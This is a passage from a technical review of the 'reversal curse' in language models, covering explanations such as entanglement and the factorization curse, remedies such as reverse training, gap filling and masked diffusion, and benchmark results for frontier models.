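Inconsistency means that the model represents an entity differently as a subject and as an answer. Earlier research suggests that a transformer's lower layers combine the tokens of a name into a representation of the entity, while its upper layers prepare the tokens of the answer. A model trained on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" therefore represents Tom Smith in the lower layers and predicts Mary Stone in the upper ones. A reverse question swaps these roles. Ordinary training does nothing to make Mary Stone's two representations match, so what the model learns about her as an answer may be unavailable when a question starts with her name.

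Entanglement means that learning about one entity disturbs the representations of others. Training can't adjust an entity's representation directly. It can only adjust the weights that build representations from names, and similar names use many of the same weights. Suppose that the names of entities a and b produce activations α and β in a layer's hidden units, and that the loss calls for changes g_a and g_b to their representations. If the activations stay constant, a step of size η changes the representation of a by

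Δa = η · ‖α‖² · g_a + η · (α · β) · g_b

The first term is the change intended for a, and the second is a change intended for b. If ‖α‖² is 1 and α · β is 0.4, then 40 percent of b's adjustment is also applied to a. The two entities stay separate only if their activations don't overlap. This derivation covers a single layer, and Wang and Sun argue that the distortions add up as the network gets deeper.

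### A design that predicts representations

To find out whether consistency would help, Wang and Sun changed what the model predicts. They adapted the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), a design that the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA model predicts an abstract representation of the missing material instead of the material itself. Their version has two parts:

- A recognition module turns each name into a vector, which is a list of numbers.
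- A semantic module takes the subject's vector and the relation, and predicts a vector for the object.

Training moves the prediction towards the recognition module's vector for the correct object and away from its vectors for other entities in the same batch. The recognition module supplies the vectors for both the subject and the target, so each entity has the same representation in both roles. The model still predicts the object from the subject and trains on each test fact in only one direction.

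The design worked, but less well as the network grew deeper. The table gives the average score over three runs, where 1 is perfect:

| Semantic layers per recognition layer | 1 recognition layer | 2 recognition layers | 3 recognition layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0.594 | 0.565 | 0.371 |
| 6 | 0.573 | 0.402 | 0.230 |

The best model had two layers in total and the worst had 21. Wang and Sun attribute the decline to entanglement, and two other results fit that explanation. Models without names did not decline this way with depth, and one with 18 layers scored 0.944 with the same number of entities. When 20 entities shared each name token instead of ten, the scores of some deeper models fell to nearly zero.

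Wang and Sun then replaced the end of the recognition module with a memory layer, a very wide layer in which only a few units respond to any given input. Here, it effectively gives each name its own entry, which removes the overlap. Scores rose sharply and fell only slightly as depth increased. Widening the ordinary layers from 768 to 1,280 units helped only a little, even though two such layers have about as many weights as the memory layer. However, a memory layer did not help a standard transformer that predicted names token by token. Inconsistency therefore seems to be the main obstacle, and entanglement limits performance once a model is consistent.

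They also tried the design on arithmetic. Given "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z", a model may learn to go from the sum, 8, to Z, but to say what Z equals, it must go from Z to 8. The design with a memory layer scored 0.718 on these deductions, while standard transformers failed. On larger problems, with roughly 400 to 6,500 facts and an answer three steps away, a small model with this design outperformed o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two 2025 reasoning systems that had all the facts in their prompts. The comparison was uneven because the small model had trained on many examples of the same kind of deduction. It also included only 20 problems at each level of difficulty.

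None of this directly shows that an ordinary chatbot fails for the same reasons. Wang and Sun inferred the two causes from the effects of removing them in small models trained on invented facts. They also had to build in knowledge that a general language model would lack. They specified in the JEPA design where an entity's representation forms, and the memory layer depended on each entity having exactly one name. They acknowledge that this layer would hinder learning when two names refer to the same thing.

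### Learning only one order of prediction

Wang and Sun's models still predicted in the usual direction, from subject to object. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Factorization Curse* that this direction is itself the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) had already attributed the reversal curse partly to the training objective, and Kitouni and colleagues turned that idea into a general definition.

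A factorization is a way of writing the probability of a text as a product of predictions. A text of two tokens has two factorizations:

P(x₁, x₂) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) = P(x₂) · P(x₁ | x₂)

A text of D tokens has D! factorizations, one for each order in which a model could predict the tokens. By the rules of probability, they must all give the text the same probability. An autoregressive model trains on only the left-to-right factorization, and nothing in that training makes its predictions in other orders agree with it. Kitouni and colleagues call this failure to agree the factorization curse. A model with the curse can predict tokens perfectly in the order it trained on but poorly in another.

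The four-token table shows how information can be present but hard to use. After one training step, B has a probability of 0.48 after A and 0.25 after each of the other tokens. If all four tokens are equally likely to come first, Bayes' rule gives the probability that A was the token before a B:

0.48 / (0.48 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 0.39

This is well above 0.25, so the table contains information about the reverse direction. But finding it requires comparing all the scores in column B, and the model uses only row B to predict what comes after B. A similar search may explain why GPT-4 could usually name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son when prompted to list celebrities and their mothers.

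Kitouni and colleagues tested their explanation on invented pairs of keys and values, each made of several tokens. The training data included all the pairs and some example questions in both directions. On new questions, a left-to-right model found the value from the key 100 percent of the time and the key from the value 0 percent of the time.

Training on a second copy of the text with all its tokens in reverse order did not help the model answer reverse questions. If the key is "t₀ t₁" and the value is "t₂ t₃", a reverse question requires the model to produce "t₀ t₁" after "t₂ t₃", but the reversed copy trains it to produce "t₁ t₀" after "t₃ t₂". A model trained to predict randomly hidden parts of the text, and so to predict tokens in many orders, answered both forward and reverse questions perfectly.

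The same gap appeared with natural text. Kitouni and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on Wikipedia passages and asked it about pairs of entities mentioned in those passages. It answered 21 percent of direct questions and about 5 percent of reverse questions correctly. It had scored about the same on reverse questions at the start of fine-tuning, so its few correct reverse answers probably came from pre-training text that stated those facts in the other order. Kitouni and colleagues suggest that such gaps could also lead models to give false answers. For example, a model that has memorized a database of soccer players, with each name before the player's statistics, may invent a name when asked which player has certain statistics.

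### Telling the explanations apart

Under all three explanations, training on "A is B" gives a model no practice at predicting A from B, and training on "B is A" would help. The explanations differ on whether a model could learn the reverse without that practice. Kitouni and colleagues call the failure inherent in next-token prediction, so they would expect success only if training makes the model predict A from B. Wang and Sun expect ordinary next-token prediction to be enough once each entity has a single, separate representation. Zhu and colleagues' theory fits either view because it describes the result in terms of weights. It predicts that reversal will fail whenever a training step on "A is B" barely affects the score for the reverse, but it doesn't rule out models in which the step affects that score more.

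Wang and Sun's successful models reversed facts that they were trained on in only one direction. This is evidence against the strongest version of Kitouni and colleagues' claim, that predicting objects from subjects always leads to the reversal curse. The claim still holds for every standard model in these experiments that took names as input.

The order of prediction also can't fully explain how some models reverse facts. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* points out that filling the gap in "___ is B" trains a model to predict A when B is on the right, while a reverse question puts B on the left. Something else must transfer what the model learned from one position to the other.

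The same paper tested this by changing only how a one-layer model encoded the positions of tokens. In ten-token sequences, every version answered at least 98 percent of forward questions correctly. Reverse accuracy was 11.5 percent when the position was mixed into each token's content. It was 43.1 percent with the rotary encoding common in current models and 99.8 percent with a method called ALiBi, both of which use position only to direct attention. A one-layer autoregressive model scored zero on reverse questions. The versions that differed only in position encoding had the same training objective, so the way a model stores and retrieves a fact also matters.

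In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined models that had learned to reverse facts by filling in hidden words. When they changed the training so that it never hid the entity that a reverse question asks for, reverse accuracy dropped to zero on all three datasets where they could make this change. Kitouni and colleagues' explanation predicts this result.

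However, Coda-Forno and colleagues found no sign that the successful models used one shared representation for a fact and its reverse. The internal states for the two were far apart. The researchers also trained a simple linear classifier to distinguish the difference between a fact and its reverse from the differences between that fact and others. It could not reliably do this for certain other facts, and which ones depended on the training method. The models seem to have stored the two directions as separate entries, although a linear classifier could miss a more complicated link. If the entries are separate, a model can answer reverse questions without the unified representation that Wang and Sun describe, and researchers cannot tell from a correct answer which kind of learning produced it.

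A better test would measure both representations and answers. Researchers could fine-tune a language model on synthetic facts in one order and measure how closely its representation of each entity as a subject matches its representation of that entity as an answer. They could then bring the two representations closer for some entities without training the model to predict A from B. If the model began to reverse facts about those entities, the result would support Wang and Sun. If it did so only after training to predict A from B, the result would favor Kitouni and colleagues' explanation. They could also test Zhu and colleagues' theory in the same experiment by measuring how much each training step on "A is B" reduces the loss on "B is A".

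## Training changes that restore the reverse direction

If a model fails reverse questions because it was never trained to predict A from B, the obvious remedy is to add "B is A" to its training text. People could write these sentences by hand for a few hundred facts, but not for the trillions of tokens used in pre-training. Researchers have therefore looked for automatic ways to provide this training or make it unnecessary. Most of these methods change the training text or the prediction task, while written reasoning avoids the problem when the model answers, without changing its weights.

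### Training on reversed text

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues kept ordinary next-token prediction but trained on every document twice, once as written and once in reverse. One of their examples, shortened here, turns "Cruise was born to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to born was Cruise", which trains the model to produce "Cruise" after his mother's name. The reversed text works like a second language that the model can recognize by its syntax. The researchers hoped that facts learned in it would carry over to normal English, as they can between real languages.

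The names keep their normal word order because the model will have to write them that way in an answer. Kitouni and colleagues' fully reversed copy, in which the tokens inside each name were also reversed, had not helped. Golovneva and colleagues used a program to detect names and keep them intact. They also tried cutting the text into chunks of random length and reversing only the order of the chunks, which takes less compute.

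They first tested the idea on invented names made of code words. The training text gave every pair in the forward order and half of them in the reverse order as well, and the test asked for the missing reversals. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Training text | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With a copy reversed word by word | 95.8 | 16.9 | 2.0 |
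| With a reversed copy that keeps names intact | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| With a copy reversed in chunks of up to three words | 100.0 | 100.0 | 79.2 |

Golovneva and colleagues then repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with the biographies of 100,000 invented people. When the model was given all six facts about a person, training on reversed text that kept names intact raised its accuracy at producing the full name from 0.0 to 99.0 percent. When it was given only the birth date, its accuracy stayed at 0.0 percent. In a reversed biography the name comes after all six facts, so the model learns to produce it from the whole set and not from any single fact.

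The same model scored only 0.3 percent when asked for the surname alone, because it could not produce the surname without first writing the names before it. A model trained on text reversed word by word scored 99.3 percent on surnames and 0.0 percent on full names. Even with this remedy, the order of words in the training text determined which questions the model could answer.

To test real facts, Golovneva and colleagues pre-trained models with 1.4 billion weights. The ordinary model trained on two trillion tokens, and the reverse-trained model trained on half of that text in both directions, so both used the same amount of computation. Given a parent's name and ten tries, the reverse-trained model named the celebrity child 10.4 percent of the time and the ordinary model 3.9 percent. Both figures are low because the models were small. Detecting names also took so much computation that the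 researchers kept them intact in only 5 percent of the reversed text.

The method worked better in fine-tuning. When a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model learned invented facts that put the name before the description, reversing the text with names kept intact raised its accuracy at producing the name from the description from 0.0 to 89.7 percent. Reversing the text in random chunks of up to 25 tokens raised it to 99.0 percent. When the facts put the description first, the model had to produce a long description from a name. Keeping names intact raised accuracy on this task only from 4.0 to 6.0 percent, while random chunks raised it to 70.0 percent, apparently because a chunk has to be long enough to hold the whole answer.

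The main drawback of reverse training is that the model processes every document twice. On nine standard benchmarks, the version with random chunks averaged 48.8 percent, compared with 49.4 for an ordinary model that used the same computing power on twice as much text. An ordinary model trained once on the smaller body of text averaged 47.5. Reverse training therefore seems worthwhile when text is scarce, but it seems to slightly harm general performance when computing power is the limiting factor.

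### Letting the model write the missing sentences

Models can easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so a model could write the reversed sentences for its own training data. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, first measured how much better Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash used information in its prompt than the same information learned by fine-tuning. They scored each candidate answer by the probability the model gave it.

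In a test using Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, the model had to choose which of four names matched a description. It was nearly perfect when the training documents were in its prompt. When it was fine-tuned on those documents instead, it was almost always wrong, although guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. It favored names that had appeared at the end of a training sentence, whatever the description.

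The advantage of the prompt was smaller for statements about nonsense creatures, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The researchers suggest that nonsense words interfere with the model's reasoning over a long prompt.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested syllogisms, in which two statements imply a third. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model should conclude that all troff are yomp. The model did better than guessing after fine-tuning on 69 such pairs, and much better when the pairs were in the prompt. They suspect that the fine-tuned model was following word associations. If it associates "troff" with "glon" and "glon" with "yomp", it may come to associate "troff" with "yomp". This gives the right answer for some syllogisms but not for most forms.

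To improve fine-tuning, the researchers had a language model write new training text in two ways. It rephrased and reversed single sentences, and it also took one document together with the whole training set and wrote out what followed from combining them. Fine-tuning on the original and new text together brought accuracy on the reversed celebrity facts close to the level reached with the prompt, and improved results on the nonsense comparisons and the syllogisms.

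This remedy works because the model infers "B is A" in context and the new training text then states it directly. The instructions for rewriting single sentences included examples of reversals. Fine-tuning itself generalizes no better than before. Generating the text requires extra computation, and any wrong inference would also become training material, although Lampinen and colleagues found that the added text consistently helped.

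One experiment weakens the original finding that fine-tuning on a fact in one direction doesn't teach a model the reverse. The training data was 2,200 short documents describing a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, copied from the real world but with nonsense words for the nouns, verbs and adjectives. Fine-tuning on these documents alone produced some correct reversals, at a rate above chance. Related facts may have helped, since a model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have trained on "eagles have wings", which is another clue that eagles are birds. Tests that use isolated facts about invented celebrities lack such clues, so they may exaggerate how badly models reverse facts in ordinary text.

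Lampinen and colleagues' comparison covered only one model, and for the largest datasets they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the model performed worse with longer prompts. When the only fact training gave about a category was its parent category, the model remained poor at drawing further conclusions about that category, and putting the documents in the prompt gave little advantage.

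### Training a model to fill gaps

The training task can also provide practice in the reverse direction without any change to the text. The experiments in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* used GLM, a family of models that can train on ordinary next-token prediction or on blank infilling, in which the model reconstructs a hidden stretch of text from the words on both sides. Hiding the name in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" makes the model produce the name from the description.

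The researchers fine-tuned GLM both ways on Berglund and colleagues' name-first facts. They also adapted Llama, which normally attends only to earlier tokens. During part of its fine-tuning they let it attend in both directions, hid 15 percent of the tokens and trained it to predict them. The other steps used ordinary next-token prediction, and the finished model wrote text from left to right as usual. Accuracy is in percent:

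| Model | Training task | Direct questions | Reverse questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, 2 billion weights | Next token | 69.3 | 0.0 |
| GLM, 2 billion weights | Blank infilling | 72.0 | 88.0 |
| GLM, 10 billion weights | Next token | 72.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM, 10 billion weights | Blank infilling | 63.3 | 74.0 |
| Llama, 7 billion weights | Next token | 67.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama, 7 billion weights | Adapted gap filling | 69.7 | 68.3 |
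| Llama, 13 billion weights | Next token | 58.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama, 13 billion weights | Adapted gap filling | 66.0 | 71.7 |

GLM's results are the most informative because each pair of results comes from the same pre-trained model and differs only in the fine-tuning task. Reverse scores could exceed direct ones because the reverse answers were names, which are easier to match exactly than descriptions.

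Neither method worked for facts that gave the description first. The adapted Llama assigned the right description a higher probability than before but rarely produced an exact match. The researchers suggest this is because a name can have many true descriptions, so the model is less likely to give the one in its training data.

Gap filling also did little for backward reasoning. The researchers trained Llama on ordinary arithmetic problems, then gave it the answer to a problem and asked for one of the starting quantities. Gap filling raised accuracy from 5.3 to 6.5 percent.

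### Masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion models use gap filling for all their training and to generate text. In training, the model fills in passages with a random share of the tokens hidden, anywhere from none to all. To generate text, it starts with every position hidden and fills them in over several steps, in any order.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* explains how practice on "___ is B" can help with "B is ___", where B is on the other side of the gap. In a model with one attention layer, the score of A at the gap is a sum over the tokens in the prompt:

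score(A) = Σₖ αₖ · s(xₖ → A)

Here xₖ is the token at position k, αₖ is the attention it receives from the gap, and s(xₖ → A) is the evidence it gives for A. In many current models, position affects only αₖ, so the evidence B gives for A is the same wherever B appears.

Training a model to fill in the blank in "___ is B" raises s(B → A), which the model also uses to complete "B is ___". Next-token training on "A is B" raises s(A → B) but leaves s(B → A) unchanged, just as it left row B unchanged in the four-token table.

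Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, all evidence starts at zero, and B receives half of the attention in both prompts. A training step of size 1 on "___ is B" raises s(B → A) by 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and lowers B's evidence for each other token by 0.125. These changes count at half strength in the reverse prompt, so through B alone, the probability of A rises from 0.25 to about 0.30 without any training on that prompt.

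The transfer also requires the gap to attend to B when B is on the left. For rotary position encoding, the paper includes a proof that the attention scores for the two positions are positively correlated on average. The proof relies on an assumption about the statistics of the model's internal vectors that, according to the paper, nobody has established for practical models.

To test larger models, the researchers fine-tuned two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and three autoregressive ones on facts in one order. The facts were pairs of parents and children and a set of general facts called T-REx. The table gives the percentage of correct reverse answers, with each column naming the order used in training:

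| Model | Type | Parent to child | Child to parent | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Masked diffusion | 48.3 | 43.7 | 81.5 |
| Dream 7B | Masked diffusion | 50.0 | 54.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Autoregressive | 15.9 | 6.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Autoregressive | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Autoregressive | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The parents and children are real people, so a model could have learned some of the reverse facts in pre-training. However, LLaDA's probability for the correct reverse answer rose steadily during the one-directional fine-tuning, which suggests that the fine-tuning itself helped. The researchers suggest that Dream's result on T-REx may be weaker because its developers built it from an autoregressive model.

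Using masked diffusion means training or converting a whole model, because it changes how the model generates text as well as how it learns. The two diffusion models also learned the trained direction less well in the parent-to-child test, scoring 76.7 and 62.0 percent against 89.9 and 99.0 percent for the two Qwen models. The theory also doesn't explain how a model learns which relations it may reverse. Stored evidence from B to A helps the model complete "B's parent is ___", but it could also encourage a false answer to a question that merely mentions B.

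### The identity bridge

Ma and colleagues call sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" an identity bridge. Training their one-layer model on these sentences broke the tie between candidate names, even though the sentences don't state whom Alice married and the model wasn't trained to predict Alice's name from her spouse's.

The reason is easiest to see if the model's weights are laid out as a matrix with four blocks:

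| | Prompt names an A | Prompt names a B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for the As | Identity block | Reverse block |
| Scores for the Bs | Forward block | Identity block |

With ten couples, each block has ten rows and ten columns, and its diagonal holds the scores for the correct matches. Training on sentences like "Alice's husband is Bob" makes the diagonal of the forward block positive but leaves the reverse block at zero, so every A gets the same score when the prompt names Bob. The bridge sentences make the diagonals of both identity blocks positive.

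The positive scores in the reverse block come from a bias in gradient descent, the usual training procedure. Nothing in the training text directly requires them. In this model, gradient descent favors weight matrices with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches space in different directions. A matrix with a small nuclear norm tends to be simpler.

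For a single couple, each block is one number. Set the forward score to 1 and call the reverse score r. Without a bridge, both identity scores are 0 and the norm is 1 + |r|, which is smallest when r = 0. With a bridge that sets both identity scores to 1, the norm becomes

√(r² − 2r + 5)

This is about 2.24 when r = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when r = 1. The simplest matrix that fits the forward fact and the identities therefore also contains the reverse fact. Ma and colleagues prove a corresponding result for two or more couples. The weights of a trained one-layer model with ten couples matched the prediction.

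A real language model needed different sentences. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights on 100 randomly matched couples. With the plain sentence "The name of Alice is Alice", it never learned to reverse the facts. The version that worked had three kinds of examples for each couple:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

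After training on text that repeated the first example six times, the model correctly named the husband's wife for nearly 50 percent of the couples, compared with about zero after training on forward facts alone. Results were similar for parent-and-child pairs.

The second example trains the model to produce "Alice" after "the wife of", but it identifies the husband only as "Alice's husband", so the model also has to connect that description with Bob's name. Ma and colleagues show that, in their simple model, this is the same task as learning that Mike speaks Japanese because he lives in Japan, after training on another person who lives there and speaks Japanese.

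The second example can also teach the model to copy the name that follows "wife of". Early in training, the model almost always answered that the wife of Bob was Bob. This error mostly disappeared in the first 200 steps, but then slowly returned and competed with the right answer.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the length of the names. It was nearly 100 percent when the "names" were one-token numbers, but about 10 percent for three-token names. Wang and Sun found a similar difficulty with multi-token names. Accuracy also varied with weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training. It peaked at 55 percent with a value of 0.30 and fell to 12 percent at 0.15. The experiment shows that a standard language model can reverse some facts without practice in predicting A from B's name, but the method is too sensitive to be a general remedy.

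### Two entries or one fact

A model that answers in both directions may have stored one fact that serves both, or it may have learned each direction separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues tried to find out which of these gap filling produces. They used four benchmarks, each of which gave some facts in both orders to show that the relations were reversible and gave the test facts in only one:

- a set of 40,000 three-token sentences about 1,000 invented entities, with 20 relations and their inverses
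- the nonsense comparisons from Lampinen and colleagues
- the category hierarchy from the same study
- Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities

They tested two kinds of gap filling. In the first, a model used the words on both sides of a gap to predict what was missing. They used BERT-Large, an older model with 340 million weights, for this method on the three language benchmarks. In the second, a left-to-right model received a passage with gaps followed by the complete passage, and was trained to predict only the complete version. They used Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion weights, for this method. For the artificial sentences, they trained small models from scratch.

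The table gives the figures behind the drop to zero when training never hid the source, the entity that comes first in the training sentence and is the answer to the reverse question. Reverse accuracy is in percent:

| Benchmark | Attention to both sides | Passage with gaps, then complete | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
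| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

The drop is strong evidence that the model must be trained to predict the source, because the researchers changed only that feature of the training. Attention in both directions does not restore the reverse direction by itself. In a related test, they left B visible throughout training and had the model predict only the other parts of "A, relation, B". The model then could not produce B even in the trained order. A model seems to learn to produce only the items it has been trained to predict.

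With artificial sentences, hiding the source during training was nearly enough for the left-to-right model, but the model that attended to both sides succeeded reliably only when training hid the source in some examples and the target in others.

The successful models had learned more than an association between A and B. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never answered "femp" when asked what glon are more dangerous than. They produced the source only when it fit the relation in the question. Coda-Forno and colleagues accept that this could be called genuine generalization on the basis of behavior alone.

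Their evidence that the models stored the two directions separately is less direct. They measured the large gap between the internal states for a fact and its reverse as a cosine distance, which is zero when two patterns of activity point in the same direction. They took this measurement at the point where each model had to supply the answer, and averaged it over 20 facts. But the two questions have different answers, and a model about to write "Bob" should be in a different state from one about to write "Alice", even if both answers come from the same stored fact.

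Their linear classifier allows for some of this difference. If a model reversed facts by a standard operation, the step from a fact to its reverse should be similar across facts, and the classifier should detect it. For the left-to-right model, the classifier could not distinguish this step from the difference between two unrelated facts. For the model that attended to both sides, it failed mainly when the two facts shared a source. That failure is weaker evidence of separate storage, because it suggests this model organized facts around entities to some degree.

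The paper is also inconsistent about which kind of training grouped facts more strongly by source. The distances indicate that the left-to-right model did, while the classifier results and the closing discussion indicate that the other model did. The evidence for separate entries is therefore suggestive, and much weaker than the evidence that the source has to be a prediction target.

The theory of masked diffusion also supports the view that models store the two directions of a fact as separate entries. In its one-layer model, s(A → B) and s(B → A) are different numbers, and randomly masking a single sentence during training trains both. The training sentence and the reverse question both use s(B → A), but with B in different positions.

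Whether a model stores a marriage as one fact or as two entries, one for each direction, would matter when the fact changes. Suppose Alice divorces Bob and marries Carl, and a developer fine-tunes the model on "Alice's husband is Carl". If the model stored one fact, it should stop naming Alice as Bob's wife. If it stored two entries, the fine-tuning could correct only Alice's entry, and the model would still name Alice as Bob's wife. Accuracy on reverse questions can't distinguish these cases until someone updates the fact in only one direction, because both kinds of model answer correctly before then.

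## Reversed questions in frontier models

The experiments with synthetic facts used mostly small models that researchers could train or fine-tune themselves. Researchers usually test frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, on natural facts. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from 2025, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5. Nearly all of them did worse when a question reversed the order of the source text. But the gap was far smaller than in the fine-tuning experiments, and for GPT-5 it almost disappeared when the model reasoned before answering.

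### Stored facts and recalled facts

Calderon and colleagues' benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts with ten questions each. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the facts from Wikipedia and write the questions, then used web search to discard any question with more than one right answer. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

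Two of the ten questions test encoding, and the answer to both is Paterson. Four test recall, with two asking for the bassist and two for the band. Each pair has one question in wording close to Wikipedia's and one in everyday language. The other four test recognition and are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

Passing either encoding test is enough for a fact to count as encoded, but a model must pass all four recall questions to know it, because real knowledge should not depend on phrasing or direction. The table gives the results for five of the models as percentages of facts:

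| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.4 | 87.7 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.8 | 84.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 66.1 | 76.7 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 76.4 | 36.8 | 45.8 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 14.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

"Thinking" here means any chain of thought, whether the developer trained the model to write one or the prompt asks for it. The last column slightly overstates performance with thinking, because models that think sometimes get wrong a fact they knew without thinking. The table leaves out partly correct answers. If they get a weight of 0.51, Gemini 3 Pro's figures become 98.2, 74.3 and 88.7 percent, and GPT-5's become 95.7, 63.4 and 85.3 percent.

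Calderon and colleagues conclude that when the strongest models fail, they have usually encoded the fact but cannot recall it. Part of the difference between the first two columns comes from the scoring rules, though. A model with an independent 90 percent chance of passing each question would be scored as encoding 99 percent of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but knowing only 66 percent (0.9⁴). The effect is smaller in practice, because a model that can answer one question about a fact is more likely to answer the others.

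The Gemma 3 family shows how the results change with size. All figures are percentages, and the last column comes from dividing the facts that a model recalled without thinking by the facts that it encoded:

| Weights | Not encoded | Encoded but not recalled, even with thinking | Share of encoded facts recalled without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 85.2 | 13.0 | 6 |
| 4 billion | 56.7 | 28.9 | 24 |
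| 12 billion | 35.3 | 32.8 | 37 |
| 27 billion | 23.1 | 31.6 | 47 |

Recall failures more than doubled as encoding failures fell. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models store more facts but don't necessarily get better at using them. The last column supports a more favorable interpretation. The larger models had more recall failures because they had encoded more facts. The largest model was about eight times as likely as the smallest to recall an encoded fact directly.

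### The gap between the two directions

To compare directions, Calderon and colleagues counted only encoded facts and required a model to answer both phrasings of a question correctly. GPT-5 without thinking recalled 82.9 percent of these facts when the question followed Wikipedia's order and 74 percent when it reversed it. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower on reverse questions. These scores can't be compared with GPT-4's 33 percent on celebrities' parents in 2023, because the questions and scoring were different.

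GPT-5's scores suggest that it recalled roughly 65 percent of the encoded facts in both directions, 18 percent only in the direct one, 9 percent only in the reverse one and 8 percent in neither. A model that had learned every fact in Wikipedia's order alone should almost never succeed only in reverse. For the 9 percent recalled only in reverse, other documents may have given the entities in the opposite order, or the reverse question may have contained better clues.

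Some reverse questions contain extra clues. The film *There's Still Tomorrow* premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, but other films did too, so the reverse question has to add that Paola Cortellesi directed it. A model could find the film from the director's name and ignore the festival. Such clues would make the measured gap smaller than the true one.

Reverse questions remained harder when Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis on all the facts, not just the encoded ones. Counting only encoded facts could also have created part of the gap, because the encoding tests ask for the same entity as the direct questions. Reverse questions were also harder in a separate comparison of answers of the same type, such as people with people. These checks do not rule out an effect of fame, because writers can mention one person or place much more often than another, as with Tom Cruise and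 his mother.

Models recall well-known facts more reliably than obscure ones. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and recalled 84.6 percent of those it encoded. For the least-visited fifth, it encoded 94.5 percent and recalled 63.3 percent of those. In 104 statistical tests across the 13 models, Wikipedia-like and everyday wording never produced significantly different results, so the models seem to generalize across wordings much better than across directions.

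### Recognizing an answer from options

The gap disappeared in multiple-choice questions, where nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the association in both directions, and that the reversal curse is only a failure to recall it.

The encoding tests do not support that inference because they test only one direction. A model that completes the passage about Love and Money has produced Paterson from a text that names the band, which does not show that it can produce the band's name from Paterson. Some evidence suggests that models store the two directions separately. If so, a model can pass the encoding test for a fact without having stored the reverse. The case for a two-way association therefore rests on the multiple-choice results.

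Multiple-choice questions can also be easy for reasons unrelated to the fact being tested. In a question about the band that Paterson formed with "three former members of Friends Again", one of the wrong options is Friends Again, which a model could reject just by reading the question.

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, compared open and multiple-choice questions under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned chat models on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities and then asked for the name or the description, with and without four options. Guessing would score 25 percent on the multiple-choice questions. The open scores measure how many words of the right answer appear in the response, so a score of a few percent may reflect only shared words:

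| Model and training order | Open, direct | Open, reverse | Multiple choice, direct | Multiple choice, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, name first | 94.4 | 2.7 | 71.8 | 78.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, description first | 86.1 | 4.9 | 31.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3 70B, name first | 94.8 | 3.3 | 76.0 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, description first | 95.8 | 5.5 | 26.7 | 24.1 |

In the name-first results, as in those from WikiProfile, the models could recognize names that they could not produce. The description-first results are stranger, because a model could answer Uriah Hawthorne when asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies" but did little better than chance when it had to pick him from four names.

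Lin and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to start from names when recalling facts. They told four fine-tuned models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option, and in every test at least 70 percent of those facts began with a name. For example, one model wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed "Abyssal Melodies" and then chose him. Measurements inside two of the models also indicated that, in the middle and later layers, names influenced the choice more than descriptions did.

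The tendency may come from pre-training. In a sample of English Wikipedia sentences that mention a person by name, the name was in the grammatical subject about 77 percent of the time. Lin and colleagues did not train a model on text with a different balance, so this remains a hypothesis. They tried to train the tendency away, but scores on the description-first facts stayed close to chance after 20 passes through the text instead of three, and after training on worked multiple-choice questions about other people. Gap filling greatly improved answers to open reverse questions about name-first facts but did little for multiple-choice questions about description-first ones.

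### Checking each option forwards

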